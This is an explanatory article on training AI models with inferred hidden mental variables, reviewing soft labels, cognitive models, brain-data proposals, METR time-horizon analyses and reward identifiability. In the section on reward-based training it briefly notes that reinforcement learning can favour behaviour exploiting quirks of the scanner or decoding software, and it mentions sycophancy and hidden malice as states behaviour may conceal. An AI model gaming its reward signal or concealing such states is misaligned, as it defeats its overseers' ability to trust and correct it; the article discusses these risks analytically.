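# Training AI models on hidden cognitive variables inferred from human behaviour

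## What it means to train an AI model on hidden mental variables

Training an AI model on hidden mental variables means estimating something about a person's state of mind, such as how confident they were or which options they weighed, and then training the model to match that estimate. Ordinary training data records what people wrote, said, chose or labelled, but usually little about the beliefs and doubts behind those acts. Some neuroscientists and cognitive scientists propose to recover some of this missing information and train general-purpose models on it. Nobody can look up the true value of a hidden variable, so every training target of this kind is an inference that can be wrong.

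### One answer, two states of mind

Suppose two people label the same small, blurry photograph "truck". One is certain, while the other thinks it could almost as well be a car and picks truck because the form allows only one answer. The dataset records two identical labels, so the difference in their certainty is lost. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) describes an extreme case in which everyone who labels an image is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another. They all give the same answer, so the pooled labels show perfect agreement about an image that nobody could identify with confidence. Labels from a thousand more people like them would not reveal that uncertainty.

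Their remedy was to ask people for the missing quantity. They showed 248 people images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Each person named the most likely category and gave it a probability, could add a second choice, and marked any categories that the image definitely did not belong to. If someone put 70% on truck and 20% on automobile, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories that the person had not ruled out. The result is a soft label, which is a set of probabilities, whereas the usual hard label is a single category. Image classifiers trained on soft labels from about six people per image did roughly as well as classifiers trained on the pooled hard labels of about 51 people. The two scored 1.37 and 1.33 on cross-entropy, which measures how far predictions are from human judgements (lower is better), against 2.03 for training on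 one hard label per image. Each answer took people longer to give, which partly offsets the benefit of needing fewer people. The probabilities also did not purely reflect each person's own confidence, because the instructions asked people to think about how 100 other crowd workers would answer.

Disagreement between people is easier to collect than doubt within one person, since it takes only several ordinary answers to the same question. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on the full spread of answers with classifiers trained on the majority vote. Training on the full spread raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, while accuracy stayed level for politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs. It also reduced the mismatch between the model's spread and the human spread,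 by 32% for the photographs and by 13% and 16% for the two text tasks. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but its per-dataset figures average about 20%.) The classifiers were small and the tasks narrow, but the results show that a model can be trained on information the usual label discards without reducing accuracy.

### How a model learns, and from what

Systems such as ChatGPT run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between their units. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text, images or audio through the network. A language model is trained at this stage only to predict the next word or word fragment, and when it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation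 slightly more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, selected set of material. They can train it to imitate examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a score (the reward), and shifts towards answers that score well.

A supervision signal is the target that training compares with the model's output or internal state. The target is the next word in pre-training, the example answer in imitation, and the score in reinforcement learning. Training is outcome-only when the signal is final behaviour or a correct answer, with no information about how anyone reached it. The two truck labels are an outcome-only signal.

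### Inferring what nobody recorded

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. A latent cognitive variable is one in a person's mind, such as a belief, a level of confidence or the strength of a preference. Collins and colleagues inferred theirs by asking people about them. Psychologists more often use a cognitive model, which describes mathematically how hidden variables produce behaviour.

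Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, work through a simple example. A person plays two slot machines, A and B, that pay out with different and unknown probabilities. The model assumes that the player carries around an estimate of each machine's worth, Q, and revises it after every play:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (reward − Q(old))

The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. A second equation turns the estimates into a choice:

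probability of choosing A = exp(β × Q_A) / [exp(β × Q_A) + exp(β × Q_B)]

When β is zero, the player chooses at random, and as β grows, the player more often chooses the machine that seems better.

To fit the model, a researcher tries out values of α and β on the record of one person's plays. Each pair gives a probability for every choice the person made, and the researcher keeps the pair that makes the whole sequence most probable. The researcher can then use the first equation to calculate Q at each moment of the session. If α is 0.3 and the player wins twice on machine A and then loses on it, Q for A rises from zero to 0.3, then to 0.51, and then falls to 0.357. If β is 3 and the player has not yet tried B, so that its Q is still zero, the model gives a 74% chance that the player will choose A again. The player never reported any of these numbers and may be unaware of them.

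These hidden numbers are estimates of worth only if the equations are right. Wilson and Collins also describe a model of pure habit, which tracks how often the player has recently chosen a machine and ignores the payouts. With the same learning rate, its hidden number for A after those three plays is 0.657. That number rose after the loss, while the other model's number fell. Both models may still fit a short run of choices fairly well.

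### The "cognitive dark matter" proposal

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, March 2026, revised in August) makes the fullest case for training on such variables. The name is an analogy with the dark matter that astronomers infer from its pull on galaxies. The three researchers infer the cognitive kind from the fact that people get by in the world using abilities that leave few traces in ordinary data. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) had already used the image for what lies behind a visual scene but can't be seen in it, such as intent, causality and the function of objects.

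Mineault and colleagues start from the claim that hidden processes cause behaviour, which hardly anyone would dispute. They then argue that the data used for AI mostly records the behaviour, in text, images and other digital traces. This is plausible as a claim about proportions, but it is not absolute, because people also write about their thoughts, as in "I think it's a truck but I wouldn't bet on it". They give reasons why some processes are especially faint in the data. People monitor their own thinking in private, a flash of insight happens only once, and much social reasoning takes place in conversations that never reach the internet.

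The next step in the argument is more contestable. It claims that abilities that depend on poorly recorded processes come out unreliable in the trained model, and that this explains why AI is "jagged", or brilliant at some hard tasks but clumsy at some easy ones. Mineault and colleagues support this link with a survey of benchmarks and brain datasets, but the survey shows at most that the weak spots coincide with thin data. Thin data is one possible cause. Network design could be another, and other researchers are trying to close the same gaps with new architectures.

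The last premise is that better records of the process would improve the models. The revised paper calls whether this kind of training instils the missing abilities "an empirical question". It proposes roughly 500 hours of well-labelled recordings as a first milestone before anyone pays for more. That figure comes from experience with earlier neuroscience datasets of about that size, which other laboratories reused widely. It is not based on an estimate of how much data would change a large model's behaviour, and the paper says the scaling laws needed for such an estimate do not exist yet.

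The proposal rests on a simple causal scheme. Brain activity, X, causes both the ordinary training data, Y, and other measurable behaviour, Z. In the photograph example, X includes the doubt, Y is the word "truck", and Z might be a long hesitation before the click. A model trained only on Y has to infer X from its faintest effects, while Z provides more evidence about X. The scheme also explains how the paper can define cognitive dark matter as hard to infer from behaviour alone and still propose to infer much of it from behaviour. The behaviour it proposes to use is Z, which experimenters can time to the millisecond in tasks they design, and which the web does not contain.

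Training on Z is useful only if Z carries information about X that a model could not already extract from a very large amount of Y. It may not, since a hesitation might come from a sticky mouse rather than doubt. The extra information must also be relevant to tasks that someone wants done.

Mineault and colleagues name three sources of data:

- Variables inferred by cognitive models. Researchers would collect behaviour on a large scale while people plan, make complex decisions or reason about other minds, fit models to it, and use the fitted models to generate training data.
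- Process data, meaning records made while a person performs a task. Eye movements and mouse movements show what someone attends to, and in "think-aloud" studies people describe their steps as they take them.
- Neural recordings paired with behaviour, which come closest to measuring X itself, though through noisy instruments.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar position by considering only brain imaging. Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, writes brain activity over time as B(t) and observable actions as A(t), and treats the actions as a projection of the activity, much as a shadow is a projection of an object. A brain scan gives an approximation, B*(t), which Donoso hypothesises contains some of the content of B(t) that is missing from A(t). The paper is theoretical, and even if the hypothesis is true, the extra content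 could be useless for training if it is mostly noise or concerns things like posture and hunger.

### Four routes into training

Researchers have proposed several ways to use an estimate of a latent variable, such as a person's confidence, in training. These methods differ in how strongly they push the model to use the variable rather than just be able to produce it.

The most direct is an extra prediction target. The model does its usual task and also predicts the variable, and training minimises a combined error:

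total error = task error + λ × error in predicting the variable

where λ sets how much the addition counts. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) suggests doing this with the outputs of BEAST, a cognitive model of how people choose between gambles. The weakness is easy to see. A network can learn to report confidence accurately through one output while the answers that come from another ignore it.

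That paper used a different method, synthetic data. Human choice datasets are small by machine learning standards, so the researchers used the cognitive model to generate a large artificial one, trained a network on it, and then fine-tuned the network on real human choices. Mineault and colleagues want to extend this method to planning and social reasoning. They point out that language models already learn from written reasoning traces, which resemble the searches through possibilities that psychologists described decades ago. Once the cognitive model exists, it can easily generate plenty of data. But a network that copies the generated choices may not contain anything like the variable that generated them. It also learns the cognitive model's mistakes, which the later human data may not correct.

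Donoso would use the variable as a reward. Developers now commonly fine-tune models on people's ratings of answers. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", signals from a person's brain would serve as the feedback. Because recordings are scarce, they would be used only at the steps where they help most. A reward has an advantage over a side prediction because it shapes what the model does. However, reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits quirks of the scanner or the software that decodes the signals.

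A latent variable can also constrain the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews several cases in computer vision. In one, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it, and Lindsey and colleagues trained a vision model's internal activity to match the map of clicks. The resulting models relied less on fine, brittle detail and were more robust to images subtly altered to fool them. This kind of training acts directly on the network's internal activity, while the other methods act only on its outputs. However, two systems can have similar internal patterns and use them differently.

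The roadmap also suggests a more radical design, in which a language model first generates hidden "brain tokens" that represent brain activity, then generates text conditioned on them. Donoso's "chain of thought from human brain" is a closely related idea. If this design worked, the inferred process would be an intermediate step in producing the answer, though the model could still learn to ignore the tokens.

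### How this differs from checking steps, and from building a mind by hand

Process supervision, in the broad sense, is any training in which a model is rewarded for, or learns to imitate, the intermediate steps as well as the result. The best-known example comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They used 800,000 of these marks, covering 75,000 solutions, to train a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and took the one with the highest score, which was correct for 78.2% of a set of competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% using a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% using a majority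 vote. The large reward models were trained on different collections of solutions, which makes the comparison less clear, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where only the type of feedback varied.

Step labels are expensive. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field has moved towards automatic labelling, for instance by using software that checks formal logic, or by continuing from a given step to see whether a right answer follows. More recently, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that direct step labels may not always be necessary. Its model judges whether a solution's final answer is correct and is rewarded on that verdict alone, yet it also gets better at checking individual steps. But this relies on wrong steps tending to produce wrong answers, and on someone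 being able to check the answers.

Few of the abilities on the dark-matter list have that structure. Mineault and colleagues accept that process supervision helps in mathematics, but turn to latent variables because for most tasks nobody knows the correct intermediate steps. A second reader can check whether a line of algebra is valid, whoever wrote it. A label saying that a person was 51% sure is correct if that person was 51% sure, however foolish that was, and there is no written step for a second reader to check. Step labels in mathematics steer the model towards good reasoning, while cognitive labels steer it towards human reasoning, good or bad, so on some tasks even perfectly measured labels would make the model worse.

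The proposal also differs from older attempts to build human cognition into software. SOAR and ACT-R, two long-running cognitive architectures, use hand-written components and rules to represent mental processes directly. Mineault and colleagues judge that such systems taught psychology a good deal but never grew into general-purpose AI. Their plan changes the training data and keeps the existing network and learning algorithms. They hope that a module for self-monitoring, or something that does its job, would form because the training data rewards it, without anyone having to write one. Engineers would not need to know in advance how the mind is organised, but they would lose the one clear advantage of hand-written rules, which is being able to open the program and see whether a component is there.

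### Failing in more understandable ways

Mineault and colleagues expect a benefit beyond higher scores. They write that models that reproduce human cognitive processes will "fail better", in ways that people can anticipate and correct. To illustrate how current models fail, they asked leading models of late 2025 to write a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces but often filled it with positions that break the rules of chess, although the chess software already loaded into the page could have caught the error. A novice programmer might have botched the dragging but would have checked that the puzzles worked. Newer models have since replaced those systems, and Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that this fault might soon disappear.

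The claim about failure is a prediction, as the paper reports no experiment that trains a model on human mental processes and then examines its mistakes. The prediction is somewhat plausible, since people have a lifetime's practice at guessing where others will go wrong. But a model would learn human processes only in part. If it hesitated like a person on some tasks and made machine-like errors on others, it might mislead its users more than a model that never seemed human.

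A safety argument for these ideas predates the dark-matter paper. In a 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues divide technical safety into robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people meant) and assurance (being able to verify that it does), and place fine-tuning on brain data under the first two. They argue that a system can copy human behaviour through shortcuts that happen to work on the training examples, then fail badly when circumstances change. A system that had also learned the process behind the behaviour would have fewer shortcuts available. They recommend copying only selected human properties, since human traits also include war, bias and gullibility.

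According to the roadmap, measured latent variables should be most useful where ordinary labels are hard to get: moral judgements and complex emotions; skills that people cannot explain, such as avoiding an accident while driving; multi-step planning where the process is itself the goal; and states that may not match behaviour, such as intent, malice or sycophancy. Safety researchers have most to gain from measuring this last group, but these measurements are also the hardest to check, because behaviour is the usual evidence for a hidden state and here it may be misleading. Evidence was limited when the roadmap appeared. It reports gains in vision and speech but no clear demonstration on a problem directly relevant to safety. The one attempt it cites to fine-tune language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions found no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

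## Whether present AI systems lack what these variables would supply

Training on hidden variables is worthwhile only if current models lack something the variables would supply. Mineault and colleagues think the models do. They argue that AI is strong where training data and tests are plentiful and weak where they are scarce. They support this with a count of benchmarks and brain datasets, a small programming test, and a comparison of how success falls with task length in models and in people. All of this evidence is observational. The researchers compared existing systems and datasets but did not train models on different amounts of data to see what changed.

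### Counting benchmarks and brain recordings

The researchers took all 37 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025. They sorted these with a scheme from earlier work on AI agents that divides mental functions into three tiers. L1 contains functions that AI performs well, such as language comprehension. L2 contains those with partial progress, such as planning and working memory. L3 contains those that are "rarely explored" in AI, such as social reasoning, lifelong learning and cognitive flexibility (changing strategy when the situation calls for it). GPT-5.2 labelled each benchmark with the functions it tests, and the benchmark's tier was the highest tier among those functions. Nearly all the benchmarks were in L2. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose rules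 the solver has to discover, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer support.

This result is weaker than it looks. If L3 means functions that AI research has rarely explored, a shortage of L3 tests is almost true by definition. L1 tests are probably missing because developers drop tests that their models have mastered; GPT-4's launch in 2023 still included several L1 tests. The researchers ran the labelling 50 times, but that only checks whether GPT-5.2 labels consistently. L3 also fits the paper's own list of dark-matter abilities poorly. L3 includes tactile perception and the regulation of bodily functions, but has no entry for abductive reasoning, which means inferring a possible new explanation from observations.

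The survey of brain data covers 21 neuroimaging datasets with intensive recordings of their participants, mostly on vision and language, which are both L1. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label about 12,000 neuroscience preprints from 2025 and re-analysed an older collection of imaging papers. That wider literature often covers L2 functions and sometimes L3, but typically in short experiments on a single question.

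So AI does well at roughly the things that neuroscientists have recorded at length. The recordings cannot be the reason, since language models learned from text and vision models learned from photographs. The thesis is about ordinary training data, and none of the analyses measures how much trace of each function that data contains. A more mundane explanation for the overlap is that pictures and sentences are easy to show to someone in a scanner by the thousand and easy for developers to download by the billion. The survey does establish that anyone who wanted to train a model on large recordings of flexible or social thinking would have to make the recordings first.

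### Failing on long tasks

The chess app example is slightly better supported than an anecdote. The researchers gave each of three models the same prompt ten times, scored by hand whether the board worked, and used a chess library to check whether the positions were legal. They give no figures for the results, reporting only that no model managed the task reliably. They also tried the task interactively with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which did not change strategy despite repeated feedback. They attribute these failures to low cognitive flexibility and poor metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking).

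The interactive sessions are better evidence for this because Claude Code could run programs and see the results, whereas in the ten-run test a model had to get everything right from one prompt. But no people did the task for comparison. A model might also produce illegal positions because it tracks a chessboard poorly, and leave them unchecked because the prompt didn't ask for a check. That wouldn't clearly be a failure of self-monitoring.

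The paper's more general argument uses figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed describing a model by its time horizon (t50), the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The shorter length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is t80.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with t50 as the half-life:

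chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / t50)

Setting the chance of success to 80% gives t80 = 0.32 × t50, so a model that completes half of ten-hour tasks should complete 80% of 3.2-hour tasks.

Mineault and colleagues calculated this ratio from METR's figures. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out near 0.32, as Ord's account predicts, but models from GPT-4 onwards came out at about 0.2. To turn the ratios into curves, the researchers used a Weibull function, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

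chance of success = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale and k sets the shape. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on, so whoever has got through the early part is less likely to fail in each later minute.

| | t80 / t50 | Shape k |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 1 |
| Models since GPT-4 | about 0.2 | 0.68 |
| People | 0.04 | 0.36 |

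They read the table as a measure of recovery. People learn during a task and notice when a plan is failing, so they can still succeed after early mistakes, while models recover less well. The horizon grew 240-fold, from four minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the ratio hardly changed. On this reading, models now make fewer mistakes per step but have not become better at recovering from them.

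The human figure is an extrapolation from two points. People completed about half of the tasks that take 90 minutes and about a fifth of those that take 16 hours. Those points fix k at 0.36, and the curve then puts the human 80% point at about four minutes, far below either observation. The models' ratios come from logistic curves that METR fits to each model's results, so it is fairer to put a logistic curve through the two human points as well. A logistic curve is symmetrical when time is on a logarithmic scale. Sixteen hours is 10.7 times 90 minutes, so the human 80% point becomes 90 minutes divided by 10.7, or about eight minutes, for a ratio of 0.09. The human and model ratios then differ by a factor of two instead of nearly five.

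A low ratio is also not good in itself. The paper's three curves are drawn to meet at the 80% point, which makes the human one look the most durable. If they met at the 50% point instead, people would do worst of the three on short tasks. By the paper's figures, Mythos completed about half of 16-hour tasks and people about a fifth. If both Weibull curves held indefinitely, people would overtake Mythos only on tasks of more than 200 hours, where both would succeed less than 2% of the time. Some of the people may have given up, so these figures do not prove that Mythos is better at long projects, but the ratio does not show that people are better either.

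A low ratio can also arise without any recovery from mistakes, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a model's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest a half-life of 25 hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. As length increases, success on the hard tasks falls quickly, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones and the combined curve flattens. The model then succeeds on 80% of tasks at 42 minutes and 50% at 3 hours 27 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.20, the same as Mineault and colleagues found for recent models. More generally, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that on a logistic curve any ratio below a quarter is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task.

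Tasks do seem to differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Pooling many contractors of differing skill flattens the human curve further.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help tell these explanations apart. If difficulty varies a lot between tasks, a model that succeeds once will usually succeed again. Zhao used this agreement between runs to re-estimate the failure rates in METR's data and found no evidence that they fall as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older dataset, the estimates suggested that they rise. These results assume that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one, and Zhao's own experiments show that this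 assumption can be wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. In further tests, Zhao traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. To find out whether models recover from mistakes, METR would need to record whether each run is still on track partway through.

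The horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon is about 12 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, and Mythos's horizon is right at that limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47% but barely affects how fast they grow. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The same ratio may therefore mean different things at four minutes and at 16 hours.

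### The missing abilities in late 2026

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

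None of this is much evidence about lifelong learning. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and METR compares a model's performance on them to that of a new hire or freelancer with little context. A model could do a week's work at that standard and still be no better at the job a month later. Mineault and colleagues complain that models need retraining on huge datasets to absorb new information, and longer time horizons do not show otherwise.

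The evidence on metacognition is mixed, partly because researchers use the word for different things. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) distinguish calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the actual rate of success, from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that claims 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration and no sensitivity. Psychologists also divide sensitivity by skill at the task, to avoid mistaking that skill for self-knowledge. Their survey cites some studies that find reflective behaviour in language models and others that find the models' confidence judgements still far from effective. Mineault and colleagues' statement that current models "consistently overestimate their abilities" is firmer than that literature supports.

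Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. (Griffiths also worked on the dark-matter paper.) They listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as backtracking and setting goals, and looked for them in 192,000 written reasoning traces from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The models showed nearly every element, but used them differently from people. They most often started building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was. When people went wrong, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on their own difficulties, while the models' reasoning still read smoothly when their answers were wrong. The models also monitored themselves less than people did on ill-structured problems. This is probably the best evidence that something like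 metacognition is weak in models, but the study compared only words, and a model might register a difficulty without writing about it.

Abductive reasoning is harder to test. Mineault and colleagues argue that leaps to a new explanation are so rare that datasets hardly capture them. The closest test is one that Newsroom America describes, in which METR asked models to come up with their own ideas for new evaluations. The models failed, but a person new to METR might also struggle to design an evaluation that its researchers would use, so this is weak evidence that the models lack an ordinary human ability.

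For cognitive flexibility and social reasoning, the paper relies on evidence from older systems: the chess sessions, ARC puzzles that people solved easily and models did not, and examples of tone-deaf or manipulative chatbots. These are also the two abilities for which its survey found an established benchmark in the 2025 launch documents. Developers were already measuring both, so they are weak examples of gaps in AI measurement.

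### What reinforcement learning could explain

A rival explanation is that models become good at whatever a computer can score. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and software can check a proof or run a program's tests far more easily than it can judge a research plan. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It found no acceleration on a test whose format recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, though there was too little earlier data to be sure.

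Mineault and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest that the larger post-training programmes that began with GPT-4 recovered some of the functions people rely on in long tasks. If so, models can acquire at least some of the missing abilities without measurements of human minds. Mathematics provides further evidence. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out most of the false starts, yet OpenAI's models have now proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up". Li and colleagues contrast this achievement with models' failures on much simpler problems. The evidence from mathematics is imperfect because developers have also trained models on worked reasoning and on step labels, though the labels don't record anyone's hidden beliefs.

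Li and colleagues also improved performance without retraining, by instructing models to follow the order of steps found in successful reasoning. On a dilemma, for instance, a model would first identify the conflicting values, then list possible resolutions, then work out the consequences of each. For the strongest models, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas, while weaker models got worse. The strong models evidently had abilities they did not use unprompted. The result also partly supports Mineault and colleagues, because information about the reasoning process helped, although it was given as an instruction and not as training data.

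OpenAI's own figures don't fit either explanation neatly. The company published *Research acceleration* (2026) in November, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Code is among the most plentiful kinds of training data and among the easiest to test automatically, so under either explanation the agents should have done better on the coding tasks, though some tasks may just be harder than others.

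A correlation between scarce data and weak ability is some evidence that missing process data causes the weakness. But difficulty of scoring could produce the same correlation by itself. If nobody knows how to score a task, there will be few benchmarks, little reinforcement learning and few large experiments for it. METR's judgement tasks cannot separate the two explanations, because they lack both an automatic check and a record of how people do them.

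More useful cases would be abilities that are easy to score or have a detailed record of the human process, but not both. Mathematics comes close to being easy to score with little record of the process, and models have done extremely well at it. The opposite case would be an ability that is hard to score but that researchers have recorded people using in detail. If training on such records improved models where reinforcement learning had stalled, the dark-matter thesis would gain real support. Mineault and colleagues looked for brain datasets of that kind large enough to train on and found that none exist yet.

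## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about the mind behind it

However much human behaviour researchers record, they still have to infer the thinking behind it, and some hidden variables stay ambiguous. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which ones. There is a related argument that an inferred variable can add only so much to a model that already has the data it was inferred from.

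A hidden variable is identifiable from a given kind of data if only one value of it is compatible with unlimited data of that kind. Under the slot-machine model's choice rule alone, the two estimates of worth are not identifiable from choices. The rule depends only on the difference between them, so adding 5 to both leaves every choice probability unchanged. A player who thinks both machines are wonderful and one who thinks both are terrible could make the same choices forever. Doubling the estimates and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scale is ambiguous too. The full model can fix the level of the estimates only because it assumes that they start at zero and move towards payouts of 0 or 1.

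### Working backwards from actions to goals

Much of the formal work on this problem concerns goals. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to everything that can happen, and finds a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An engineer might use it to learn from good drivers how much weight to give pedestrians relative to stop signs, instead of setting those weights by hand.

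The main obstacle, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy, is that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. One of them is a reward of zero for everything. Someone who cares about nothing cannot do better or worse, so every policy is optimal for them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the condition that a reward has to meet. Suppose, for simplicity, that the observed policy takes action a₁ in every situation. It is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

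(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each situation, P_a holds the probabilities of moving from one situation to another after action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the policy collects from each situation onwards. The condition therefore requires that a₁ never lead somewhere worse, on average, than another action would. The sum of any two reward functions that satisfy the condition also satisfies it, so the solutions fill a whole region. To choose one, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that put a wide gap between the best action and the next best, and rewards that are zero in most situations. These are sensible tie-breakers, but a person's goals may not be clear-cut or few.

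The alternatives are not all as silly as caring about nothing. Suppose a student walks from home through a park to the library, and a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Perhaps entering the library is worth 10 to her and nothing else matters. Or perhaps reaching the park is worth 9 and the library is worth nothing, but she loses 1 for each step she lingers in the park and 10 if she turns back. From home, the walk is worth 9 on both accounts, and every other route compares with it in the same way on both, so watching her walk will never show which account is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general recipe, called potential shaping:

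new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ can assign almost any number to each situation (in the example, it assigns 10 to the park and zero to everywhere else). Over a whole journey, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting point, so the totals for all routes from the same starting point change by the same amount.

### Rational, perverse or indifferent

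The example of the student assumes that she acts sensibly on her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the actions has to infer both. Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway.

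Take someone who drinks tea every morning although coffee is also on offer. Three accounts fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Offering the person five dollars to drink the coffee wouldn't show which of the three drinkers they are. If they take the money, they could be a rational drinker who likes five dollars more than tea, an anti-rational one who dislikes five dollars more than tea, or an indifferent one with a slightly more complicated habit. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including this one. Watching the person in more environments can remove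 some of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but it can't distinguish between these three explanations.

Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A program for the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour needs only one extra line, which runs the planner on the reward, to produce the behaviour itself. A few more lines turn the behaviour into any of the three accounts in the table, so each of the three is almost as simple as the simplest account. Reversing the true account takes only a minus sign on the planner and another on the reward, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

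The true account is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how people go wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to specify the size of every such bias, and the behaviour doesn't show how much of each price comes from bias and how much from taste. The claim that the true account is longer is a conjecture. The rest of the argument holds for programming languages in which operations like "negate" and "find the largest" are short, but not for every language, since someone could invent one in which the true account is a single character.

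The result is easy to overstate, because people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Cognitive models contain such assumptions too. In the slot-machine model, reversing the sign of both β and the estimates of worth leaves every choice probability unchanged. The researcher reasonably rules out this reversed player, who favours the machines they think are worth least, by requiring β to be positive.

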